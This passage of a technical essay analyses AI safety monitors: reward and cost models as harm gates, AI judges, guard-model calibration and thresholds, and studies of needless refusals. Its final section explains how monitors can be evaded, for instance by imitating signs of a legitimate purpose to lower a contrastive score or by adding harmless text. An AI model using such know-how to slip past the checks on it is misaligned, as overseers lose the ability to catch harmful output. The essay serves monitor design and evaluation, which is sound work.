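The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a monitor that blocks everything below 0.4 passes the harmful answer, at 0.5, and blocks the good one, at 0.3. No other threshold helps, because any threshold that passes the good answer also passes the harmful one. The harmful answer has a lower reward than only one of the three harmless responses, the refusal, so using low reward as the sign of harm gives an AUROC of 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

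Subtracting 1 from both rewards for the harmful prompt would fix this. The refusal would score 1.0 and the harmful answer −0.5, so a threshold of 0 would separate the harmful answer from the refusal and the good answer. But the change would not affect the training loss, so the comparisons provide no basis for choosing the shifted rewards over the original ones.

In practice, one network scores all prompts, so the constants for each prompt are not completely arbitrary, and similar prompts probably get similar ones. Scores are hardest to compare between kinds of prompt that training never links. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong preferences are, gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The same problem arises when comparing scores between requests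 for weapons and requests for recipes.

The fault is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect the usual uses of a reward model. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt depends only on the differences between their rewards. Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward for each prompt, and c(x) adds the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt. The constant matters only when a monitor applies one threshold to many prompts.

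*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration layer to turn rewards into probabilities for uses such as safety gating. The layer would also have to take the prompt into account, because a single increasing function for all prompts would still score the harmful answer above the good one.

### The worse of two responses may be acceptable

Even within a single prompt, comparing two responses doesn't show whether either is acceptable. A recipe for chips that warns about hot oil is slightly safer than one that doesn't, but both are fine. The reward gap between them could be the same as the gap between two sets of instructions for making a bomb, where the vaguer set is safer but still unacceptable.

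*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of ties as a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model, because the training data must mark one response as better even when both are equally good. The formula can still represent indifference by giving each response a 50% probability of being preferred. But a tie would not help a monitor much, because two equally harmful responses can also tie.

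Ganguly and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested T3, their detector that stores only safe examples, on Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset of preference pairs. They treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3, the other anomaly detectors and the existing safety classifiers all had an AUROC of about 0.5. The preferred responses included toxic text, such as lists of profanities, and the cosine similarity between preferred and rejected responses was above 0.95.

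The researchers blame the data, and the way it was labeled supports that explanation, because "rejected" means only that someone preferred the other response. If harmful text is equally common among preferred and rejected responses, even a perfect harm detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 on this test. T3 did far better, with an AUROC of 0.98, on attacks that disguise harmful requests as students' questions, where its stored examples were safe. A team that builds a benign reference from the preferred responses in preference pairs would store harmful text as an example of what to allow.

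### A zero point from safety labels

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit. This required a fixed boundary, so they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm, where a higher score means more harm.

Crowdworkers first labelled each response on its own. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The workers then compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a pair in which response w is more harmful than response l, the cost model's loss is

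L = −log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w·C_w) − log σ(s_l·C_l)

where C is the cost and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the ordinary comparison. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues point out that the label terms are comparisons too. Each compares a response with an imaginary one that is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. A harmful response should rank as more harmful than the borderline one, and a safe response as less harmful. The borderline response is the same for every prompt, which puts costs for different prompts on a common scale.

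If the cost in the invented example is the reward with its sign reversed, refusing the harmful prompt has a cost of −2.0 and complying has a cost of −0.5, so both answers count as safe. Adding 1 to both costs puts the compliant answer above zero, where it counts as harmful. The comparison term stays at 0.20, but the two label terms together fall from 1.10 to 0.79, so they make training favour the shift.

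The final cost model, trained on data from all three rounds of the project, got 86% of the safety labels right but only 70% of the rankings. The ranking accuracy may be close to the best possible, since crowdworkers agreed about safety only 66.5% of the time. Label accuracy was 96% in the first round and about 85% in the second, which was the first to include prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers. The final model's 14% error rate on labels combines misses and false alarms, but it is far from what a monitor with a 1% FPR needs.

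Training with the combination reduced the share of harmful responses on the researchers' evaluation prompts from 53% to 2.5% over three rounds. Harmlessness improved much less when they used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost instead, probably because labels alone do not show which of two harmful answers is worse, so the model gets little reward for a partial improvement. A monitor that only has to pass or block a response has less need for that detail.

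Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can overwhelm the labels and push a safe response above zero because it is slightly worse than other safe ones. Their argument is about counting. K responses to one prompt yield K labels but N = K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. In their example, the safest response has a fixed cost C₁ of −0.9, and a slightly worse but still safe response settles at the cost C₂ where

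σ(C₂) = (N/K)·σ(C₁ − C₂)

With five responses, N/K is 2 and C₂ comes out at about 0.1, on the unsafe side.

This objection does not quite fit Dai and colleagues' loss, because their label terms appear once for every pair and so increase in number with the comparisons. The factor N/K then becomes 1, and the solution is C₂ = C₁/2 = −0.45, which is safe for any number of responses. The objection does apply if a developer counts each response's label only once, but giving the label terms more weight easily avoids the problem.

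### Training on absolute labels only

Pandit and colleagues dropped the comparisons. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 2,500 prompts with responses, each labelled safe or unsafe, so their cost model is really a content classifier. They then ran both cost models on 1,000 responses from a chat model trained with Safe RLHF, and human experts checked the responses that each cost model passed.

| Cost model | Responses passed | Judged safe | Judged unsafe |
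|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (comparisons and labels) | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Pandit and colleagues (labels only) | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The Safe RLHF cost model was far too strict. At least 714 of the thousand responses were safe, but it passed only 86 of the safe ones, a false-positive rate of at least 88%. One response it flagged told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith.

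The table also shows that the replacement missed at least 25% of unsafe responses. It let 72 unsafe responses through and blocked 214 responses, so at most 286 were unsafe in total. By similar reasoning, the older model missed at most 11%. The two cost models therefore trade off misses against false alarms very differently, and moving the older model's threshold might have closed part of the gap.

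The older cost model flagged 906 responses from a chat model whose training should have pushed costs below zero, which is also odd. Different prompts could be the cause, but so could a mismatch in input format or threshold. The same thing happened on XSTest, where the number of proper answers to the 250 safe prompts was 221 according to the experts, 225 according to the new cost model, and 18 according to the Safe RLHF cost model.

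The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of absolute labels. Pandit and colleagues deliberately included safe responses that contain sensitive terms, such as an educational text on ethical hacking. These hard benign examples could explain much of the improvement, as similar examples did for other content classifiers. The labelling rule differs too, since any content that could assist misuse counts as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. A correct answer to the nurse who asks about a toxic dose would probably be wrongly labelled unsafe.

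Absolute ratings help only if they measure harm. *WildReward* (2026) takes its labels from real conversations, using a language model to sort users' reactions into five grades of satisfaction. Each response gets its own rating, but a user who receives working instructions for a crime may also write "Perfect answer". Because users may react angrily to justified refusals, the method includes a separate check that sorts refusals into justified and mistaken ones. This check does not address harmful answers that pleased the user.

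Researchers have also combined the two kinds of score. To discourage needless refusals, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages an ordinary reward model's score on harmless prompts with the verdict of an AI judge that looks only for refusals. It also describes a refusal scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a response that scolds the user or shuts down the conversation. Each grade has a written definition, so a 4 should mean the same for every prompt. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a family of probabilistic reward models. A richer model from that family could represent uncertainty about a response's grade, but a threshold would still need grades with a fixed meaning.

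### Scoring against a reference response

A team with a reward model but no safety labels can remove the constant by subtracting the reward of a reference response y₀ to the same prompt:

d(x,y) = r(x,y) − r(x,y₀)

c(x) cancels because it appears in both terms. A standard refusal is the obvious reference because it exists for every prompt. Suppose a refusal of the harmless prompt in the invented example scores −0.6.

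| Response | Reward | Reward minus that of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Good answer to harmless prompt | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Poor answer to harmless prompt | −1.0 | −0.4 |

A threshold of −1 now separates the harmful answer from the others. A threshold of 0 would also block the poor answer, which is unhelpful but harmless, because the reward measures overall quality.

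Subtracting the reference's score makes prompts comparable only if the reference should get the same score on every prompt. *ResponseRank* notes that fixing one reference item anchors all the other scores to that item's value, so any error in that value carries over to them. A refusal is about equally harmless whatever the prompt, which makes it a sensible zero for a cost model trained on harm alone. But a general reward model, which also measures how good a response is, should score a refusal high on a harmful prompt and low on a harmless one. If the model overrates refusals and gives 2.0 to the refusal of the harmless prompt as well, the good answer drops to −1.7 after the subtraction, below the harmful one.

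Other common adjustments do not replace the reference. Reward centering, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, subtracts a running mean, so it removes only a constant that all prompts share. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) standardises scores within each of five reward models before comparing how they score different ways of refusing or answering. This puts the models on a common scale but also leaves each prompt's constant in place.

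It also matters which model writes the reference. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. If the monitored model was built on the same language model as the reward model, and the reference comes from a different one, the difference d will include this bias. Generating the reference with the monitored model should reduce it. The case for reference responses rests mainly on algebra so far, so a team would have to measure the false-positive rate for itself.

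### AI judges that compare and AI judges that rate

An AI judge, a language model instructed to evaluate responses, can compare a response with a reference or rate it alone on a scale. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how easily irrelevant features sway each kind of judgment.

The researchers used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, with answers from six language models. Four open models served as judges. For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded which one the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style. They instructed the rewriting model not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. They then counted how often the rewritten answer won. In the pairwise version, the judge saw each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second position. In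 the other version, it rated each answer separately from 1 to 7.

The table also shows how often the judges recognised a tie in a second test, where both answers followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style.

| Judge | Pairwise verdicts changed | Ratings-based verdicts changed | Ties, pairwise | Ties, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
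| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Irrelevant style changed about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of verdicts based on ratings. The three styles had almost the same effect, and larger judges did no better than small ones. Presumably, when a judge has to choose between two equally good answers, its choice depends on whatever other differences there are.

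Some of the ratings' stability may come from a coarse scale. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would never change its verdict and would recognise every tie. When Malik and colleagues had AI judges rate responses from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several candidates the same rating. But coarseness cannot explain all of the stability. Tripathi and colleagues also paired a correct answer with one that broke up to three formatting instructions, and made the faulty answer sound assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the faulty answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of the ratings barely changed.

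Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. In another test, Llama 3 judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 8% to 11% of cases. A reward model trained on these verdicts gives each response a single score, so it cannot match all three.

None of these tests asked the judges about harm, so the 35% and 9% are not error rates for safety monitors. Still, a polite or confident tone may well distract a judge from dangerous content in the same way. For a monitor that judges one response at a time, the results favour rating the response against written criteria. If a reference response is necessary, its style should be as close as possible to the monitored model's.

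### Safety benchmarks and needless refusals

Reward models score well on current safety benchmarks, but most of those scores come from comparing responses to the same prompt. The safety part of RewardBench 2 has 450 prompts. For each one, Malik and colleagues combined one response that does not comply with the request with three that do. The reward model passes if it scores the noncompliant response highest, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

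The best reward models in the original results were right about 97% of the time, including one with only 8 billion parameters. General language models used as judges did worse, with 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 90% for Claude Opus 4, although their providers' safety filters may have blocked some requests. The researchers also trained their own reward models. With one starting model, changing the preference data raised the safety score from 81% to 88%, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters did not help.

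These scores don't show whether a reward model also favours needless refusals. Since the right response in every item is the one that does not comply, a model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. In the published example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun and a refusal is counted as correct, which is debatable. The older *RewardBench* (2024), which is still in use, includes harmless prompts with alarming words to test whether reward models avoid rewarding a mistaken refusal. *ARES* (2026), which repairs weaknesses in reward models, reports a safety average of 97.6% on it. The gain that *ARES* highlights, from 78.7% to 94.8%, is on prompts that a model should not answer, and an average can rise even when scores on the harmless prompts fall.

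One part of RewardBench 2 does address the opposite problem of overstated differences. For 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, it checks whether the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A safety version could use several acceptable responses to a sensitive question and several harmful ones. Passing would show that a model can tell a slightly worse response from an unacceptable one, at least within that prompt.

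The high scores may also depend on clean test data. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on perturbed inputs, using the safety parts of RewardBench 2 and another benchmark, RM-Bench. Nearly all the models showed a high risk of failure, and RewardBench 2 exposed more weaknesses than RM-Bench.

To test whether a reward model can serve as a monitor, a team would have to pool responses from many prompts and apply one threshold to all of them. The pool should contain harmful answers, good answers to benign counterparts of the same prompts, and poor but harmless answers. The team can then measure TPR at 1% FPR, as for any other monitor. It can also check how often the model scores a refusal above a good answer on the benign prompts, which matters most if the reference is a refusal.

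## Setting the threshold and calibrating the score

A monitor's raw score may be a cosine similarity, a difference of distances, a probe's output or a reward. An operator needs a threshold to act on the score, and may also want to read it as the probability that an input is harmful. Setting a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs requires only a sample of harmless traffic, whatever the scoring rule. Converting the score into a probability also requires harmful examples and an estimate of how common harmful inputs are.

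### A threshold from harmless traffic

To hold the false positive rate at 1%, an operator can score 10,000 harmless exchanges, sort them by score and set the threshold at the 100th highest score, known as the 99% quantile. The method uses only the order of the scores, so their units don't matter. A poor score will still catch few harmful exchanges at that threshold.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many harmless exchanges score above the threshold. If 100 out of 10,000 do, that count typically varies by about 10 from sample to sample, so the true FPR probably lies between 0.8% and 1.2%. For a target of 0.05%, only five exchanges in a sample of that size would score above the threshold, and the true rate could easily be half the target or nearly double it. Reaching the same relative precision as for the 1% target would take 200,000 harmless exchanges.

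Few teams can check that many exchanges by hand, but where harm is rare, they can set the threshold using unlabelled traffic. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those. A threshold that flags 0.05% of all traffic then flags about 0.042% of harmless traffic, which makes the monitor slightly more lenient than intended. The sample has to come from the service being monitored, because the right threshold can differ a lot between sources, as it did for the codebook detector.

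The sample also has to be made up of whole answers if false alarms are counted per answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, a monitor that rescores an answer after every sentence and stops it once the score passes the threshold. Each sentence is another chance of a false alarm, so if each had an independent 0.5% chance, a harmless answer of 20 sentences would have a chance of almost 10%. The threshold should therefore be a quantile of the highest scores, one from each harmless answer.

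Researchers often choose thresholds for other purposes. Hua and colleagues maximised a weighted mixture of F1 and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the share of harmless inputs passed. Balanced accuracy stays the same when the TPR and FPR both rise by one point, which helps explain their detectors' many false alarms.

A quantile threshold works poorly when many scores are tied or nearly tied. If 5% of harmless inputs score exactly 1, for example, no threshold can flag just 1% of them. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier that could either answer at once or reason in writing first. Reasoning improved average accuracy but cut the TPR at 1% FPR from 40.0% to 13.8%, because it pushed scores towards 0 and 1 even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, the classifier's probability of harm for a safe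 input rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Combining the scores from the two modes kept most of the strengths of each. Na found that another reasoning monitor gave 99.8% of inputs a score of 0 or 1.

### From a score to a probability

Let π be the base rate and Λ(x) the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule,

P(harmful | x) / P(benign | x) = Λ(x) · π/(1 − π)

The left side is the posterior odds of harm, after the monitor has read the input, and the last factor is the prior odds of harm, before the monitor reads it.

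A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items has prior odds of 1, so the odds it outputs estimate Λ(x) directly. An output of 0.9 means odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the prior odds are 1/9,999 and the posterior odds 9/9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. Only an output of 0.9999 would mean an even chance of harm. If a share α of the training items was harmful, the correction becomes

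corrected odds = output odds · (1 − α)/α · π/(1 − π)

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built LLaDA-Guard, a monitor based on the likelihood ratio. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well a language model can restore them when told that the text is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. The score s is the first log likelihood minus the second, and σ(s) is the probability of harm if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. For any other base rate π of unsafe texts, the operator adds log(π/(1 − π)) to s before applying σ. At a base rate of one in 10,000, this means subtracting about 9.2.

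A raw distance can't be read that way. To get a probability from it, a team has to score labelled examples of both classes and fit a curve from score to probability, so even a harmful-only monitor needs harmless examples to produce probabilities. The curve can't improve the ranking. If a question about a Python process and a real threat are at the same distance, they get the same probability. A reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so one curve may not fit all prompts.

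The base-rate correction assumes that p(x|harmful) and p(x|benign) are the same in training and in use, and that only the proportions of harmful and benign inputs differ. Attackers violate this assumption whenever they change their methods. Training on matched counterparts also violates it, because the classifier then learns how likely an input is among harmful inputs relative to those counterparts, rather than relative to harmless traffic. The earlier example of a nurse's question (A) and an attacker's disguised request (B) shows the effect at a base rate of one in 10,000.

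| Ratio used in the correction | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful to counterparts | 0.004% | 0.20% |
| Harmful to all harmless traffic | 0.17% | 0.01% |

The second row gives the correct frequencies for that invented traffic, in which 99% of harmless inputs are general and 1% are counterparts. The matched ratio makes A's probability about 47 times too low and B's about 20 times too high. Because the errors go in opposite directions, changing π can't correct both.

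One remedy is to weight the training examples by their real frequency. If counterparts make up half of the harmless training data but 1% of harmless traffic, each counterpart gets a weight of 0.02 and each general example 1.98. But the team collected the counterparts to influence what the monitor learns, and this weighting removes most of that influence. The alternative is to leave training unchanged and afterwards fit the curve that converts scores to probabilities, using data with the real mixture. The probabilities are then right on average at each score, and the monitor keeps the ranking it learned from the matched pairs.

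### Counting alarms in a million exchanges

Take a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with a TPR of 80%.

| FPR | False alarms | Harmful exchanges caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 80 | 14% |
| 0.008% | 80 | 80 | 50% |

At an FPR of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. The middle row uses the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their final system, and six alarms in seven are still false. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign inputs, the monitor in the first row would raise 800 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of almost 99%. Operators can therefore learn very little about the alarms they will see from precision and F1 on balanced benchmarks. The table also makes the stricter thresholds look better than they are, because a real monitor would catch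 fewer harmful exchanges as the threshold became stricter.

Whether an alarm with a 0.8% chance of being real deserves action depends on the costs. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares monitors by

R = (1 − π)·FPR + π·λ·(1 − TPR)

where λ is the cost of a miss relative to that of a false alarm. The cheapest policy under this formula is to flag every input whose probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + λ). The input with a corrected probability of 0.09% is worth flagging if a miss is more than about 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. For help with a biological weapon, many operators would accept that, and for an insult, hardly any would.

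Among the six general language models that Hu tested as monitors, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest weighted error when at most 5% of content was harmful and misses were not much worse than false alarms. It flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones. The comparison leaves out the option of having no monitor. By the same formula, if 1% of content is harmful, flagging nothing is better than using OLMo unless a miss is more than 21 times as bad as a false alarm. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a miss has to be about 2,100 times as bad before using OLMo is better.

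### How well calibrated guard models are

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They take the probability that the monitor gives to its own verdict, sort the verdicts into bins by this confidence, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total number of verdicts. A monitor that is always 95% confident and right 80% of the time has an ECE of 15%.

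ECE depends on the mix of classes in the test set. The classifier whose score of 0.9 means a 0.09% chance of harm in production could have an ECE of zero on a balanced benchmark. Harm is far more common in most benchmarks used in this research than in real traffic, so their ECE results mainly show whether a monitor's odds are good estimates of the likelihood ratio. A team would still have to correct the scores for its own base rate.

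*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of calibration in guard models, which are language models trained as content classifiers. Among the nine models tested, the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, well above their accuracy. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. For WildGuard, one of the better guards, ECE ranged from 9% on answers from Qwen to 37% on answers from Koala.

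On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues present this as a warning that accurate guards can be unreliable. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more than that share to the ECE. If both figures describe the same prompts, most of the calibration error must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence rather than from overconfidence.

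Later guards do somewhat better. Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 others on seven benchmarks. Its average ECE was 8.8%, against 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and up to 25.8% for the rest. This is encouraging for a score built as a likelihood ratio, but the lead over Llama Guard 3 is small, and Llama Guard 3 is better calibrated on some benchmarks. On PHTest's harmless look-alikes, for example, its ECE was 7.5% and LLaDA-Guard's was 15.1%. Lek and colleagues also ran LLaDA-Guard as an ordinary classifier with the same weights, but they report only detection results for that version, so the ratio's effect on calibration remains unknown.

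Na's ResponseGuard uses a different contrast, comparing an input's activations with four learned reference vectors for harm and two for safety. It then applies a sigmoid to the difference between the two similarity scores. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, but at a threshold of 0.5 it interrupted 28.5% of benign answers when it checked them sentence by sentence. Even a well-calibrated score therefore needs a threshold set on harmless traffic.

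Calibration can get much worse when the input format changes. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on AI agent logs and on inputs with a custom safety policy in *UniGuard*. Each of the public guards whose probabilities they could read had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30% on at least one of three such benchmarks. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2% and 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but 49% on agent logs.

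Even on familiar formats, how a guard is run can affect its calibration as much as which guard is used. Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5% for the small Qwen3Guard on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8% for the same model and benchmark. Lek and colleagues used the model's "strict" mode, which probably explains much of the gap. A published ECE is therefore a poor guide to a guard's calibration in a deployment with different settings.

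One confidence score can be better calibrated than another but worse at ranking errors. Hu asked the six general models to state their confidence from 1 to 10. For all six, these ratings had a lower ECE than the model's token probabilities but were worse at ranking errors. Chegini and colleagues also found that stated confidence caught nothing at 1% FPR on several datasets.

### What temperature scaling repairs

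If a monitor is overconfident by roughly the same factor everywhere, a single constant can correct it. Temperature scaling divides the log odds z by a number T, fitted on labelled examples:

p = σ(z/T)

Calibrating Hu's general models with temperature scaling required temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. At T = 9, an output of 0.999 becomes 0.68. Scaling cut the expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change any verdict or the ranking of the inputs, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of harmless items.

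Temperature scaling can't correct a score for the base rate of harm. If that rate is one in 10,000, an output of 0.9 has to fall from log odds of 2.2 to −7.0, but temperature scaling divides the log odds by a positive number T, which can't make positive log odds negative. Platt scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes as learning a shift as well as a scale, can adjust the scale and correct for the base rate, provided that the fitting examples have the real mix of classes or are weighted to match it.

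The large gains also depend on fitting T to data similar to the test data. Hu fitted T on half of the items from seven benchmarks and tested it on the other half. When Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest and applied it to seven prompt benchmarks, no guard's average ECE fell by more than 2.2 percentage points, and one guard's rose slightly.

Pham and colleagues tried to build calibration into training instead. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent log. For each version, the training loss compares the model's confidence c with r, the average probability it gives to the correct label in the other versions of the same case. Leaving out two small tolerance margins, the added loss is

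a·max(0, c − r)² + b·max(0, r − c)²

with a larger than b, so that overconfidence costs more. The table gives the average ECE on the three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats.

| Calibration of the same small guard | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| One fitted temperature | 18.5% |
| Contextual calibration | 15.3% |
| Loss added in training | 7.9% |

The guard's training data included agent logs in other layouts, so even 7.9% may be optimistic for an entirely new format.

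### Contextual calibration as a contrast

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It compares the monitor's output for an input with its output for a content-free one, such as a single space or "N/A":

corrected odds = odds of harm for the input / odds of harm for the content-free input

A contrastive score can use one blank message as its benign reference. This cancels any bias that the instructions or the choice of label words add equally to every input, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. It can't cancel the effect of a topic or an alarming word, because a blank message contains neither.

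Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased guard would give a blank message even odds of being harmful. But a blank message is harmless, and a good guard should score it as safe. In the tests of Liu and colleagues, WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5% chance of being safe. Contextual calibration treats this as bias and multiplies the odds of harm for every input by 199, which turns a 2% chance of harm into 80%. WildGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. The other five prompt guards improved, but by less than three percentage points each. For responses, ECE rose for seven of nine guards, and MD-Judge's went from 11.4% to 33.3%.

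A related method, batch calibration, replaces the blank message with the guard's average output over a batch of unlabelled inputs. This would be dangerous on live traffic. If almost all inputs in a batch are harmless and their average probability of harm is 1%, the method multiplies each input's odds of harm by 99, as if half the batch should be harmful. Both methods shift the log odds, as a base-rate correction does, but neither bases the size of the shift on the actual frequency of harm.

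### What to report

A test report should let a reader estimate false alarms and misses in a service other than the one tested. Four results go most of the way:

- the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 1% or 0.1%, with the number of harmless inputs used to set the threshold;
- the FPR at that same threshold on ordinary traffic and, separately, on hard benign inputs;
- pair accuracy at that threshold, which is the share of matched pairs in which the monitor flags the harmful member and passes the benign one;
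- for any score presented as a probability, the assumed base rate and the calibration on data that played no part in the fitting.

AUROC can stay in the report, but Llorente-Saguer recommends adding low-FPR results by default, because a monitor with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at 1% FPR. The two false-positive rates need separate lines because a pooled figure depends on how many hard inputs the testers included. The threshold has to stay the same across benchmarks, because resetting it for each one means reporting on several different monitors.

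Pair accuracy exposes a monitor that judges by topic. If the monitor flags both members of every pair, or passes both, half of its verdicts are correct but its pair accuracy is zero. Random guessing scores 25%. Pair accuracy is also stricter than checking whether the harmful member scores higher. Schwarz's probes passed that check for most pairs, but no single threshold worked for all of them.

Pair accuracy has to be computed from the results on each pair, because the two error rates don't determine it. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the counterparts, pair accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if the errors fall in different pairs, to 70%, if every miss falls in a pair whose benign member the monitor also flags. Small sets give only a rough estimate. With the 100 pairs of JailbreakBench, the margin of error is almost 10 percentage points.

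## Testing whether the monitor can be evaded

A threshold set on past traffic keeps working only if new inputs are similar. People trying to evade a monitor deliberately change their inputs, and the scoring rule determines which changes help them.

### What each rule leaves exposed

A harmful-only score misses harm that is unlike its stored examples. A benign-only score misses harm that looks ordinary, as T3 did with XSTest's short, plain questions. A contrastive score has two weak points, which are visible in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

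log Λ(x) = log p(x|harmful) − log p(x|benign)

A contrastive score falls when an input looks less like known harm. It also falls when the input looks more like harmless traffic, even if all the harmful content remains. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for implicitly harmful dialogue, does this explicitly by subtracting a term for "support evidence" from each token's score. Such a term can reduce false alarms. The nurse's question about a toxic dose passes because the score counts signs of a legitimate purpose, but the score can't distinguish real signs from imitated ones.

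Adding harmless text can also change a harmful-only score. The codebook detector compares the embedding of the whole prompt with stored attacks, and any extra sentence changes that embedding. Preventing harmless additions from changing the score requires a separate constraint.

### Classifiers that additions cannot fool

Researchers in malware detection developed this constraint. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, describe each program by yes-or-no features, such as whether it imports a certain library. They require the classifier f to be monotone, which means that for any two programs x and x′,

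if x_i ≤ x′_i for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Adding a feature to a program can never lower its harm score, so if the classifier flags a program, it also flags every version that keeps the program's features and adds others. This holds even if the attacker knows the whole classifier. The guarantee doesn't cover malware that the classifier never caught, or changes that remove features.

The guarantee depends on attackers being unable to remove features easily. Incer and colleagues checked 13 categories of feature and dropped those that attackers could easily change in either direction, such as network addresses. They kept one strong sign of harmlessness, a digital signature from a trusted company, and coded it as 0 if present and 1 if absent, because an attacker can easily remove a signature but can hardly obtain one. A monotone classifier can thus use evidence of harmlessness that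 is hard to fake. For a chatbot, such evidence might include a verified hospital account, but not a user's unverified claim to be a nurse.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, use a simpler form of the constraint. Their linear classifier flags an input if

w·x ≥ |b|, with every weight w_i ≥ 0

Suppose "kill" and "person" each have a weight of 1, "Python" has a weight of 0, and the monitor flags any question that scores 2 or more. The question about killing a Python process scores 1 and passes, while the one about killing a person scores 2 and is flagged. But "How does a person kill a Python process?" also scores 2, so the monitor flags it even though it is harmless. Harmless examples help set the weights in training, but harmless features can't lower the score at run time.

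### The price in missed harm and false alarms

Averaged over five dates, Incer and colleagues' monotone classifier caught 61.9% of malware at a 1.0% false positive rate, while an ordinary classifier caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The monotonicity constraint alone doesn't explain the gap of about 13 percentage points, because the ordinary classifier also had the features that the researchers had dropped from the monotone one.

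Fleshman and colleagues compared ordinary and non-negative versions of two malware detectors and a spam filter. The attacker could only add content.

| Detector | Harm caught, ordinary | Harm caught, non-negative | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, a neural network for malware | 97.2% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Linear malware detector | 98.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 0% |
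| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 99.9% | 94.0% | 100% | 0% |

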